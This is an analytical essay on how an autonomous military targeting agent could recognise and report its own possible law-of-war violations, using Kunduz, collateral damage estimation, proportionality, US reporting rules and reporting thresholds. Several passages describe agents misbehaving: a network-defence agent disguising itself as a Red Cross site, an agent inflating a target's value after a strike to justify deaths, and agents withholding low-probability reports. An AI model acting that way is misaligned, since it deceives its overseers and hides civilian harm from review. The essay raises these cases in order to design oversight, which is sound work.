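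Hospitals have more protection than other buildings. They lose it only if someone uses them, outside their humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. The presence of wounded fighters, or of small arms that staff have taken from them, does not remove this protection. Even when a hospital is misused, the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the hospital ignores it. A rumor that fighters are "using" a hospital does not establish most of this. A machine can help with part of this judgment because a warning leaves a record. If the agent claims that a hospital had lost its protection but no log contains a warning, the strike needs to be reported.

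### Kunduz, October 3, 2015

A US AC-130U gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders (Médecins Sans Frontières, or MSF) hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz for half an hour. MSF counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, released in April 2016, gives the military's account. MSF had given the correct coordinates to several US officials, and the military had entered them properly in its no-strike database. The gunship's crew, which was supporting American and Afghan ground forces, meant to hit a Taliban-held compound about 400 meters away.

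Gen. John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, had explained much of the sequence to reporters in November 2015. The aircraft took off early for an emergency call, without a normal briefing or the no-strike information for the area. On the way, its electronic systems failed, which cut off video and email. The crew moved several miles off their usual orbit because they believed a missile had targeted them. From that distance, the coordinates they entered for the compound pointed the sensors at an open field. They looked for the nearest large building that fit the description from the ground and found the hospital.

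The crew and their headquarters had several chances to catch the mistake. When the gunship returned to its original orbit, the targeting system lined up correctly with the intended compound, but the crew trusted the physical description over the coordinates and went back to targeting the hospital. They saw no hostile activity there. About a minute before firing, they radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match. The investigators noted that the hospital had no internationally recognized medical symbol readily visible to the crew at night. Such a symbol helps attackers recognize a hospital, but hospitals are protected even without one.

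The firing began at about 2:08 a.m. From about 2:19, MSF staff told several US government representatives that their hospital was under attack. The message passed through several levels of command, and at first it was unclear who was attacking. The Special Forces commander on the ground eventually realized that it was his own gunship and stopped the attack at about 2:38. The investigators judged that several US personnel responded inadequately in those minutes. The complaint was harder to connect with the gunship because everyone involved on the American side thought it was firing at something else. An agent could have compared the location in the complaint with its own impact points almost at once, if its designers had built it to treat such a message as possibly about itself.

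The US commander in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but did not conclude that these failures were a war crime. CENTCOM explained that the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts", such as targeting civilians or protected objects. The investigators had found that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. Sixteen service members faced possible discipline, and their commanders imposed administrative measures such as reprimands, retraining and removal from command. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) noted that the military's reasoning conflicts with some interpretations of international law. The judges in the Galić case, for example, treated recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

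Whichever view of the crime is right, the military found violations in Kunduz by people who sincerely did not know they were attacking a hospital. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the inspector general found no violations, although that team had also misidentified its target in good faith. One difference may be that an American database already listed the Kunduz site as a hospital, and comparing two sets of coordinates would have revealed the mistake. An agent that reasons "I did not know it was a hospital, so there is nothing to report" would not have reported the Kunduz strike.

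### A breach that does not look like an attack

Some violations do not involve striking a physical target. In December 2025, the researchers Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese described one that a defensive AI agent could discover on its own. The Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) summarizes their argument. A military sets an agent to protect its network and lets it adapt to attackers. The agent tries many disguises and finds that attacks stop when it looks like a Red Cross website, because the attackers, acting in good faith, do not want to hit a humanitarian organization. If the agent is rewarded only for keeping the network running, it will repeat the disguise and may do so before a human operator notices.

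Kwik and Wiese's scenario is theoretical, but each step is plausible, and the agent's designers would not need to intend any of it. The protocol prohibits improper use of the red cross emblem. It also prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming protection under the law of war. A fake website that only makes an attacker break off probably isn't perfidy, since nobody is killed, injured or captured. Whether it misuses the emblem may depend on the details. The Tallinn Manual, a well-known study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts disagreed about whether the ban covers only the emblem itself or also things like a Red Cross domain name.

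An agent looking for its own violations would easily miss this one. It attacked nobody, so the distinction test described above is never triggered, and a no-strike check on its targets finds nothing. The log might read "changed server profile, hostile traffic ceased", which describes a successful defense. The harm falls on real hospitals and aid organizations, because attackers will trust their signs less next time.

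A program can check part of the problem exactly, by searching everything the agent sends out for the emblem and for the names and web domains of known humanitarian organizations. It would miss an agent that copied the look of a local hospital's appointment system without using any listed name, and someone would have to judge whether that imitation was meant to pass as medical. The Joint Chiefs allowed commands to put computer networks with protected functions, such as a hospital's, on their no-strike lists. Those lists cover what an agent must not attack, so it would need a further rule against impersonating a listed network.

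### Checking with the same mistake

An agent that misidentifies its target tends to make the same mistake when it reviews the strike. Suppose a vision model mistakes one clinic in twenty for a workshop. If a second check had the same error rate but its errors were independent, both checks would miss only one clinic in four hundred. If the same model reviews the same images, it will usually repeat its mistake, so both checks will miss close to one clinic in twenty. Running the check ten times would mostly repeat the same error, and the agreement would look like confirmation.

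The agent can make this error without favoring itself. A separate copy of the model would probably make the same error when reviewing someone else's strike from the same images. Leniency toward one's own actions is an additional problem.

The first mistake also affects what the agent looks up. In Kunduz, a check on the coordinates of the compound the crew meant to hit would have correctly found no match with the hospital's entry. Only the coordinates of the building in their sights could have revealed the mistake. If an agent's review takes the location from its target file, it can clear a strike on a hospital by looking up a different building. The label in the file can also mislead the review. Once the agent has written "workshop", a later review that reads the file and sees people carrying stretchers out of the building will probably assume they are workers carrying injured colleagues,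 which is reasonable if the label is right.

The review therefore needs some evidence that was not influenced by the original identification. That could be an impact point measured by the weapon or another sensor, a map from a different agency, or a message from people at the site. A second model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's, and models trained on similar images may make many of the same mistakes. The Kunduz crew had the hospital in view for half an hour without correcting their error, and the correction began with calls from MSF staff, who knew the building was a hospital.

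## Recognizing excessive civilian harm

Even if the agent in the invented strike was right about the workshop, the attack could have been unlawful because of the civilians it was likely to kill. The agent could not look up in a register whether that harm would be excessive, and experienced officers and lawyers disagree about this even when given the same facts.

### The rule and the narrower crime

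Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects if the combined harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, planners must not decide to launch such an attack, and whoever is carrying one out must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. According to Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, who compiled the ICRC's study of customary law, state practice has made the rule binding in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

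The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes a narrower version of the protocol's rule a war crime. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) covers a person who intentionally launches an attack knowing that the harm will be "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" military advantage. An article in the legal magazine JUSTICE notes that the drafters added the word "clearly". They also required knowledge, whereas the protocol requires only that the harm could be expected. A footnote in the court's Elements of Crimes adds that the attacker must have made the value judgment about whether the harm was excessive. Read literally, this means that someone who never asked that question can't commit the crime. The statute has no equivalent crime for civil wars.

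An agent that reviews its own strike against the criminal version will therefore miss violations that need reporting.

### Harm, advantage and the comparison

The rule requires forecasting the civilian deaths, injuries and damage to buildings, forecasting what the attack will do to the enemy, and comparing the two. The effect on the enemy is harder to determine. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) argues that the advantage must be concrete, such as destroying a tank or killing enemy fighters, and that nobody may weigh civilian deaths against "the survival of the state". Many states count the advantage of a whole operation and not just of one bomb, so a raid that draws defenders away from the main attack can have value even if it destroys little. Even then, the advantage is tied to a particular operation rather than to winning the war.

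The forecasts of civilian deaths and military advantage are both uncertain. The agent in the hypothetical strike estimated an 85% chance that the workshop was there, so it had at most an 85% chance of gaining the full advantage of destroying it. The law has no formula for discounting the advantage, but an agent overstates the advantage if it weighs the two expected deaths as though the workshop were certain to be there.

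The hardest step is comparing civilian harm with military advantage. Dead civilians and destroyed drones share no unit, so they can't be weighed on a scale, though Boogaard (2019), in *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, calls that image tempting. It is also unclear how far the harm must outweigh the advantage to be excessive. In April 2007 Wright, who was taking a course for US Army lawyers before deploying to Iraq, asked a panel whether there was any consensus on the word. An Israeli military planner, an ICRC legal adviser and an American commentator gave answers that ranged from harm that would "shock the conscience" to harm that was merely unreasonable, so the same strike could easily be acceptable under one answer and excessive under another.

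### How a collateral damage estimate works

American forces forecast civilian harm with a procedure called collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reduced it in 2015 to five questions to answer before any attack:

1. Has anyone positively identified the target?
2. Are civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could another weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
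4. If not, how many casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is that harm excessive in relation to the expected advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

Analysts answer the middle questions by working through up to five levels. They draw a hazard area around the target, with a radius that combines the weapon's effects and its likely error. If nothing protected lies inside, they call the estimate low and stop. Otherwise they go to the next level and try to shrink the area, for instance with a fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground. Only the fifth level produces a number of people:

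casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The density comes from a table with day and night values for each type of building. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, depending on the weapon and on how close the people are. Suppose a house next to the target has 2,400 square feet, half of it inside the hazard area, and the table gives five people per 1,000 square feet by day. If only the outer half of the radius reaches the house, the factor is 0.25. The estimate is 1.2 × 5 × 0.25 = 1.5 casualties, which analysts round up to two.

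A calculation like this could have produced the forecast of two deaths in the invented strike, if the agent counted every casualty as a death. The worksheet has a line for people inside the target only when the target is dual-use, so if the agent had recorded the whole building as a workshop, it would have entered nobody. Entering a 1,000-square-foot clinic with seven people in it, at a factor of 1, would have raised the sum to 8.5 and the estimate to nine. Misidentifying a building can therefore make the estimate of deaths wrong. The Joint Chiefs wrote in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

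By design, the method also excludes weapon malfunctions, people who happen to walk or drive past, and secondary explosions, which matter for a workshop that may store explosives. The 2015 edition did not require an estimate for aircraft guns of up to 105 millimeters, the kind that the gunship at Kunduz carried. The Joint Chiefs warned that the procedure is not an exact science and that nobody should present its result as a precise casualty count.

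American analysts still learn the five levels. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a July 2024 edition of the instruction. The 2015 version included a cut-off value, a number of expected casualties above which the decision normally went to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The trade publication Defense Daily reports that US doctrine dropped this cut-off in 2018. Such a number determines who has to approve an attack, so an agent would be wrong to infer that an attack below the cut-off is legally proportionate.

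### Why the number of dead does not settle the question

The rule compares expected civilian harm with expected military advantage. If an agent expected two deaths and nine occurred, the higher toll does not prove the harm was excessive and matters only as evidence about the quality of the forecast. Nasu, in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, argues similarly that under other targeting rules, civilian casualties alone do not prove that an attacker aimed at civilians or attacked indiscriminately. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, lists some ordinary reasons for a higher toll, including undetected civilians, hidden explosives and a tunnel that makes a whole block collapse. Some of these would have been nearly impossible to discover beforehand, while in other cases somebody misread the intelligence or misjudged its certainty.

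How surprising nine deaths are depends on how the forecast of two was reached. If it was the sum of many small, independent risks, nine or more deaths would occur about once in 4,200 such strikes, and the forecast was almost certainly wrong. But if the house next door is empty four days out of five and holds ten people on the fifth, the average is also two, and about ten deaths would be no surprise. If an agent records only the average, its log will not distinguish these cases. It should log the possible death tolls and their probabilities, because a commander may reasonably accept two likely deaths and refuse a one-in-five chance of killing a family of ten.

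A series of strikes reveals more about the accuracy of casualty forecasts than a single strike does. If a hundred strikes are each forecast to kill two civilians but kill five on average, the next forecast of two is no longer a reasonable basis for an attack. Analysts quoted in Defense Daily want the US military to recalibrate its estimates against real outcomes, which would reveal both overestimates and underestimates. The Pentagon responds that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with data from strikes. An agent could easily keep a record of forecasts and outcomes, provided that someone counts the dead reliably.

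In versions B and C of the invented strike, the update about the clinic counts as available information, so a reviewer should not start from the figure of two. The reviewer should first ask whether the clinic made the attack unlawful outright. If it did not, the reviewer should weigh the military advantage against a forecast that includes the people in the clinic.

Two deaths can also be excessive. If the enemy had already moved its equipment out and left a few broken rotors, destroying the workshop would gain almost nothing, and killing two neighbors to do it would be hard to defend. The strike can separately violate the precautions rule. The ICRC, in a report on an expert meeting about proportionality, treats incidental harm as lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm. If the neighbors were away every night and the workshop would still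 be there, the attacker should have waited until dark, even if two deaths were not excessive for a target of that value.

### How far human experts disagree

An agent's judgment would be easy to grade if experts agreed on the answers. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do by asking participants how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each of two wartime scenarios. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the sample included 289 academics from 11 countries who work on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens.

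The researchers judged whether people in a group gave similar answers, responded to the relevant facts, and resisted bias. Unlike the lay participants, academics and officers did well on relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither expert group's answers were as similar as the researchers considered reasonable. In both expert groups, Americans and non-Americans differed greatly in how much they agreed among themselves. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

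Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute that what was missing was a coefficient to convert an attack's military value, if someone could assign it a number, into a permitted number of deaths. The researchers had hoped that experts would supply this coefficient, but the experts could not. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later article by three of the researchers, concludes that the experts' disagreement casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance.

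The officers gave these answers on paper, with no lives at risk. The study also predates the war in Gaza that began in 2023, so its comparison between American and Israeli officers may be out of date. Asking for a number also reveals disagreement that a yes-or-no question might hide. Two officers who name limits of five and fifteen deaths would both reject an attack expected to kill a hundred. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor similarly expected disagreement over close cases, but thought reasonable commanders would agree in many others that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

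Some of the disagreement probably reflects people's values, in which case better information would not remove it. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) reports on six studies with thousands of participants in Israel and the United States. In most of the studies, people read about an attack on a military headquarters in a populated area and stated the highest number of civilian deaths they would accept. Their answers varied with political ideology.

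### Testing an agent without an answer key

The exam for American collateral damage analysts can have a pass mark, set at 80%, because the estimation procedure has right answers. Knowledge of the legal rule can be tested in the same way. A question in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of military test questions for language models, describes a target with significant military value and 15 expected civilian casualties. The correct option restates the proportionality rule, so a model can choose it without being able to judge whether 15 is too many. Except in extreme cases, an accuracy score for that judgment would mostly measure agreement with whoever wrote the answer key.

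An agent's verdicts can still contradict each other, and a tester can detect this without knowing which verdict is right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied this idea to human rights cases and bail decisions. For the human rights cases, the researchers had a model rephrase one fact without changing its meaning, checked the result by hand, and measured whether the decision changed. A harder version rephrased the fact that the model under test had attended to most. For decisions such as bail, they relied on ranking. A worse criminal record should not make bail easier to get, even if nobody knows who deserves it.

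Similar tests work for strikes. Rewording the target description should not change the agent's verdict, and raising the expected civilian deaths from two to six should never make an attack more acceptable. A stricter test uses the agent's own ratings of how valuable each target is. Suppose it accepts five expected civilian deaths to destroy a workshop, but rejects three to destroy a headquarters it rates as more valuable. At least one of those verdicts is wrong unless the agent can name another relevant difference between the attacks.

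An agent that approves everything would pass all of these tests, so testers must also check that its verdicts depend on the facts. They can raise the expected deaths step by step, or lower the military advantage, until the verdict changes. If it never changes, the agent is not applying the rule. The point where it changes also shows how many deaths the agent tolerates, which differs between models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found that LLaMA-3.1 tolerated more expected civilian harm in simulations than GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5.

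The agent should also recognize when reasonable commanders would disagree, and testers can measure how accurately it does this. They could show forty officers the same file and ask the agent to predict how the officers will split. If 22 call the harm excessive and the agent predicted near-unanimous approval, its prediction was wrong, whatever the right verdict is. The choice of officers matters, since an American panel and an Israeli one might split differently. Still, predicting disagreement helps a commander more than a confident verdict does, and a predicted split is a good reason to send the case to a human.

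### Evenness and the price of an advantage

Some people expect machines to apply rules like this better than humans do. *Warfare* (2026) quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said in 2005 that military robots do not get hungry, feel fear or forget their orders, and predicted that they would do a better job than humans. This argument is stronger for proportionality because officers disagree, so the number of civilians an attack may kill can currently depend on which officer is on duty. A single model that passed the consistency tests would at least give two similar villages similar protection, and its decisions would not be affected by the desire for revenge that an officer might feel after a friend is killed.

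An agent that compares civilian deaths with military advantage needs a value for that advantage, which comes from people. A commander may set it in an order, or developers may set it, perhaps without noticing, through their choice of training examples. If the value is too high, an agent that applies it consistently will kill too many civilians everywhere it operates. Replacing a hundred officers with a hundred copies of one model also removes the stricter officers who might have objected.

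The case for evenness still holds despite this reply, but someone has to choose the value openly and answer for it. Governments have been reluctant to do even less than that. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that a casualty cut-off is critical because it forces a conversation about how many civilian casualties are acceptable. The cut-off gave people a number they could dispute before an attack, although it did not set how many civilian casualties a given military advantage would justify.

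### Raising the advantage after the strike

Because there is no agreed unit for comparing civilian deaths with military advantage, an agent can defend its own verdict without falsifying any facts. Suppose the log for the invented strike contains the forecast of two deaths but describes the advantage only as "drone workshop". Asked after the attack to explain whether it was proportionate, the agent writes that the workshop was a key node in the enemy's drone campaign, that the campaign threatened a whole brigade, and that destroying the workshop may have saved hundreds of lives. Each claim is arguable, and together they could make almost any death toll look acceptable.

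The military advantage claimed for an attack is easier to revise than the civilian harm. Relatives, hospitals and journalists can count the dead, but few people outside the attacking force can check the military value of a workshop.

The remedy is to record the expected advantage before the strike, in a log that the agent can't edit. The entry should say what the target does for the enemy, what destroying it would change and for how long, how likely that is, and who made the estimate. It should be specific enough to check, such as "builds about 30 drones a week, replaceable in a month" rather than "critical infrastructure." This adds little work, because Voss already lists the value of damaging or destroying a target among the questions that intelligence should answer before a decision, and no one can answer the fifth question in the Joint Chiefs' procedure without that information. The agent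 can write the entry in a second, so lack of time is a weak objection.

The ban on hindsight means this entry stays the same whether searchers later find three hundred drones in the ruins or an empty room.

Even if the agent must record a target's value early, it may learn to call every target critical because it expects a review. Reviewers can look for this by comparing entries across many strikes and checking whether drone attacks decreased as the agent predicted. It would be better still if someone other than the firing agent set the value. An intelligence officer who values the workshop before seeing the casualty forecast has less reason to choose a number that makes the attack look acceptable.

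## How much suspicion is enough to report

The duty to report requires an agent to judge only whether somebody should look into an incident. An agent may still be able to do this when it can't judge whether nine deaths were excessive. US rules have defined the suspicion needed to report in three ways since 1998, and two large commands applied a much stricter test than outside reviewers thought the rules allowed.

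### Three versions of one definition

VanLandingham (2022), in *Directive 2311.01 on the Law of War Program (U.S. Dept. Defense)*, dates the first directive to 1974 and describes it as a reaction to atrocities by American troops in Vietnam, including the My Lai massacre. Officers had kept the massacre quiet for about a year, so a rule requiring people to report what they had heard addressed a real failure.

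The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Program* (1998) defined a reportable incident as "a possible, suspected, or alleged violation of the law of war". It had no test of credibility and gave no one the task of deciding whether an allegation deserved a report, so read literally, it covered a rumor as well as a video. All military and civilian personnel had to report such incidents, and any commander who obtained information about one had to send it up the chain of command immediately.

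The Department of Defense directive *DoD Law of War Program* (2006) kept those words and added "for which there is credible information". This raised the threshold, but it is unclear how far, because the directive did not define "credible", name the person who had to judge it, or set a time limit. Higher authorities who received a report had to request a formal investigation by military criminal investigators. An officer who passed on a weak allegation could therefore start a criminal inquiry into colleagues, which was a reason to read "credible" strictly.

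The 2020 version, now in force, covers potential violations and leaves the decision to a unit commander or other responsible official. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General (2021), the drafters wanted to end ambiguity in the old wording. Under their definition, information is credible if a reasonable commander would think it "sufficiently accurate to warrant further review". The commander considers how reliable the source is and whether other information supports or contradicts it.

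The definition is slightly circular, since information counts as credible if it is worth reviewing. This helps in practice because the commander only has to decide what to do next. The 2020 text also replaced automatic referral to criminal investigators with referral only when the case warrants it.

The new definition is narrower in one respect. For operations outside armed conflict, the 2006 version covered any conduct that would violate the law of war if a conflict existed, while the 2020 version covers only conduct that would be a war crime. An agent that carelessly damages a hospital's network in a peacetime cyber operation might have caused a reportable incident under the 2006 version but not under the 2020 version.

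Even when commanders consider an allegation unsupported, they must forward it to the combatant commander, who runs all US forces in a region, with a note that the information was not credible. Credible allegations go further, to the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The threshold therefore determines how far up the chain of command an allegation goes.

This safeguard depends on someone making an allegation. If an agent estimates a 3% chance that it hit a clinic but tells no one, its commander has no allegation to forward. A military could extend the safeguard to agents by treating every such estimate as an allegation, even if the agent later dismissed it.

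The Department of War had not revised the directive as of August 2026, but its June memorandum on public casualty figures complicates the meaning of "credible". The memorandum defines credible information as accurate enough "for the purpose for which the information will be used". A press release needs a figure the department can defend. The department tells staff who lack one to give no estimate. It also tells staff not to cite as authoritative any figures from designated terrorist organizations, from government bodies those groups control, or from sources that rely on them.

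The memorandum covers only public communications. In some wars, the first count of the dead comes from a health ministry under such a group's control. That count might justify a review of the strike even if it is unfit for a press release. An agent given both documents could easily apply the stricter meaning to reporting and dismiss the only early sign that something went wrong.

### How commands read "credible"

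Central Command, which covers the Middle East, read the 2006 wording as requiring positive confirmation. Its officials held preliminary inquiries or full investigations before calling an allegation credible, however long that took. From 2018 through 2020, special operations units in the region forwarded ten allegations against US personnel up the chain of command. The lawyers at both commands involved considered none of them credible, so none became a reportable incident. The commands still sent all ten to senior Pentagon offices through a different channel, "out of an abundance of caution".

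They did not do this for two complaints that reached the inspector general's hotline. The person who made the first complaint had already reported the matter to a supervisor, who took no action. An initial civilian-casualty review had too little information to determine whether the strike was lawful and recommended a formal investigation. That investigation ended seven months after the incident, and Central Command concluded from it that the allegation was not credible and had never been reportable.

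The Department of Defense Inspector General disagreed. The complainant had professional training in the law of war and access to extensive data about the incident, and the first review had left the question open. The allegation was therefore credible when the complainant made it, whatever investigators found later. The inspector general judged the decision not to report by what was known at the time, much as the Rendulic standard judges an attacker's decision. The second complaint was harder because it arrived after an investigation had ended, but it described inconsistencies in that investigation, and the inspector general thought reporting it was the more cautious choice.

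Central Command's lawyers acknowledged that earlier allegations that had needed further review would have been reportable under the 2020 definition, so the new definition would have changed the outcome on the same facts.

Africa Command made the same mistake after the definition changed. GAO's *DOD Law of War Policies* (2024) found that the command's instruction, last updated in 2014, did not define credible information, gave only part of the definition of a reportable incident, and did not tell units to forward allegations they considered unsupported. Command officials told GAO they judged credibility only after a formal investigation. GAO replied that if an allegation needs a formal investigation, it is already credible enough to report.

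An agent could make the same mistake by writing "further analysis needed before this can be classified as reportable". Under the 2020 definition, an incident is reportable once there is information that warrants further review. The agent can continue its analysis, but it should send the report first.

Few of the people who applied these rules had practiced recognizing a violation. The inspector general's staff reviewed 15 training briefings from special operations units and found that four gave no guidance on reporting. A Joint Staff analyst who observed exercises could not recall one that required a command's staff to recognize and respond to a potential incident. One Special Operations Command exercise did include a possible unlawful killing by partner forces, which developed over several days until the unit commander had to report it. AI developers looking to military exercises for examples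 of officers noticing a violation would probably find few.

### Missing records

GAO also tried to collect every allegation against US personnel in the Africa and Central Command areas from 2012 through 2022. It obtained 47, all but one from Central Command's area, and treated that number as a minimum because the records had gaps. Central Command's files lacked nine of these allegations. The task force fighting the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria could produce two of the 17 that GAO traced to its area.

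The Pentagon's operations center, which is supposed to alert senior leaders, could not find three reports that Central Command had emailed to it, or the only one from Africa Command. Someone had recognized and reported a possible violation in all four cases, but the center's staff said they had not sent the required notifications because they had no record of the reports.

GAO made two recommendations. Africa Command carried out the first by updating its instruction, and GAO closed that recommendation after receiving the new text in October 2024. The second, a system to keep comprehensive records of allegations, was still open in July 2026. The Pentagon argued in August 2025 that guidance it had updated two years earlier was enough, but GAO found that the wording had changed little.

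Related work on civilian harm has lost funding and staff. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that a data platform for tracking such harm was on course for first use in October 2025 until the department's components stopped funding it. Many of the specialist staff left or moved to other work. The Under Secretary for Policy rejected the inspector general's call for a plan to ensure that the department complies with the law requiring a civilian casualty policy. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Civilian harm and law-of-war allegations are recorded in separate systems, but measuring how often an agent's judgments are right would require both sets of records.

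### The British test

Section 113 of Britain's *Armed Forces Act 2006* applies when a commanding officer becomes aware of an allegation or circumstances that would indicate to a reasonable person that someone under their command "has or may have" committed one of the serious offences the Act lists. The officer must then make sure, as soon as is reasonably practicable, that the service police or the armed forces' joint serious crime unit knows about it. For lesser offences, section 115 lets the officer choose between telling the police and arranging an appropriate investigation.

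The words "may have" set a low threshold, and the reasonable-person test means an officer can't avoid the duty by being personally unconvinced. The report goes to police rather than up the officer's chain of command. Because "circumstances" are enough, an officer who sees a map with a clinic under the impact point has a duty to act even if nobody complains.

The British duty is narrower because it covers only offences by people and misses violations that are not crimes. An AI agent presumably can't commit a service offence, so an officer would have to suspect a human, such as whoever launched the agent or ignored its warnings. If the agent simply made a mistake, section 113 might never apply, while the American rule could still require a report. The British duty also begins only when the officer becomes aware of a possible offence, which again depends on what the agent passes on.

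### Turning the threshold into a number

A commander can apply the standard "warrants further review" case by case, but an agent that has to sort thousands of events needs something closer to a numerical threshold. Decision theory can provide one if someone is willing to compare the harm of missing a violation with the harm of reporting a lawful action.

A needless report has a cost, C_false, which includes reviewers' time and perhaps a delayed mission. A missed violation has a cost, C_miss, which includes lost evidence, survivors who get no help, and a fault that nobody corrects. If p is the probability that a violation occurred, the expected cost of reporting is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of silence is p × C_miss. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

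p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed report is 49 times as bad as a needless one, the threshold for reporting is a probability of 1/50, or 2%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. The ratio of 49 is only an illustration, because the directive doesn't specify a threshold or how much worse one error is than the other. But it requires a report whenever information merits review, which fits a low threshold much better than a high one.

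The formula also implies that a command that waits until it is 95% sure before reporting is treating a needless report as 19 times as bad as a missed violation. I doubt many commanders would defend that ratio, but waiting for a completed investigation implies one close to it.

Using an agent can make a missed report more harmful and a needless one less of a burden. A human crew's mistake may be a one-off, but a flaw in a model is present in every copy, so one missed report can allow the same error at many other sites. The agent can also assemble a report in seconds, with its logs attached, although a person still has to read it. Someone other than the agent should decide, before any attack, how much worse a missed report is than a needless one. An agent that decided this afterward could justify not reporting by exaggerating the value of its commander's time.

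The probability p should reflect everything the agent knows when it decides whether to report, including what it learned after the attack. In version A of the invented strike, that includes the nine deaths where the agent had expected two. Suppose that 2% of such strikes involve a violation. Suppose also that a toll this far above the forecast follows 30% of the strikes that involve a violation and 3% of those that don't. The probability of a violation is then

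(0.02 × 0.30) ÷ (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 17%

That is well above a 2% threshold, so the agent should report the strike without knowing anything about a clinic.

### A thousand strikes

A low threshold produces many false alarms. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 strikes, 20 of which involve a violation, and it flags 95% of the violations and 10% of the lawful strikes. It will report 19 violations and 98 of the 980 lawful strikes, or 117 strikes in total. Despite the high detection rate, only about one report in six is a true case, because lawful strikes are so much more common.

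The next table compares this agent with other policies, using a penalty of 1 for each needless report and 49 for each missed violation. It assumes that five of the 20 violations would eventually be proved without an early report.

| Policy | Reports | True cases reported | Needless reports | Missed violations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 980 |
| Wait for proof | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 735 |
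| Report what the agent flags | 117 | 19 | 98 | 1 | 147 |
| Report everything | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 0 | 980 |

An agent that waits for proof looks reliable to its command because every report it sends turns out to be right, and the 15 cases it misses don't appear in any file. Reporting every strike would in theory miss nothing, but it is as bad overall as reporting nothing. If a first review takes two working days, 1,000 reports need 2,000 days of work, while 117 need 234. A commander who received all 1,000 would also learn nothing from the agent's judgment, because the reports would only repeat the list of strikes.

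The table treats every needless report as equally harmful, which is too simple. Reviewers who find nothing in five reports out of six may start to skim and miss true cases that the agent flagged. If the reports were ranked by probability, reviewers could look at a 60% case before a 3% one. They could also check the agent's low estimates against what they find.

The result also depends heavily on how common violations are. If only two of the 1,000 strikes involved a violation, the same agent would produce about 102 reports, about two of them true. Each flagged strike would then have a 1.9% chance of being a violation, just under the 2% threshold, so under the formula the agent should no longer report on the flag alone. It would need a quick second check based on different evidence, such as comparing the impact point with the newest no-strike list, to identify which flagged strikes are more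 likely to be violations.

Nobody knows how often strikes violate the law of war. The task force in Iraq and Syria carried out at least 35,045 strikes between August 2014 and December 2021, and GAO found 17 allegations from its area over a slightly longer period, or roughly one for every 2,000 strikes. But allegations are not confirmed violations, some may have had nothing to do with strikes, and the records were incomplete. If commands recognized few of the violations, the true rate could be much higher. An agent that learned its starting estimate from these records would build the commands' past failures to report into that estimate.

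### Whether a stated 2% means 2%

The decision rule works only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often violations actually occur. If an agent gives each of 500 strikes a 2% chance of involving a violation, about ten should involve one. If 40 do, the actual rate is 8%, and a threshold that looks cautious would leave many violations unreported.

To measure calibration, testers group predictions with similar probabilities and compare the average prediction in each group with how often the predicted event occurred. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error. Testers also use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not.

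Calibration error and the Brier score can both hide the errors that matter here. If 20 of the 1,000 strikes are violations and an agent gives every strike a 0.1% chance of being one, its calibration error is only 1.9 percentage points, which would look very good on most tests. Its Brier score is 0.0200, hardly worse than the 0.0196 of an agent that says 2% every time. Yet the first agent understates the risk by a factor of 20 and would never report anything at a 1% or 2% threshold. A logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that happens, rates the first agent about 40% worse than the second.

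Besides calibration, testers have to check that an agent gives true violations higher probabilities than lawful strikes. The agent that answers 2% every time is perfectly calibrated on these strikes, but it gives a strike on a clinic the same probability as a strike on a tank.

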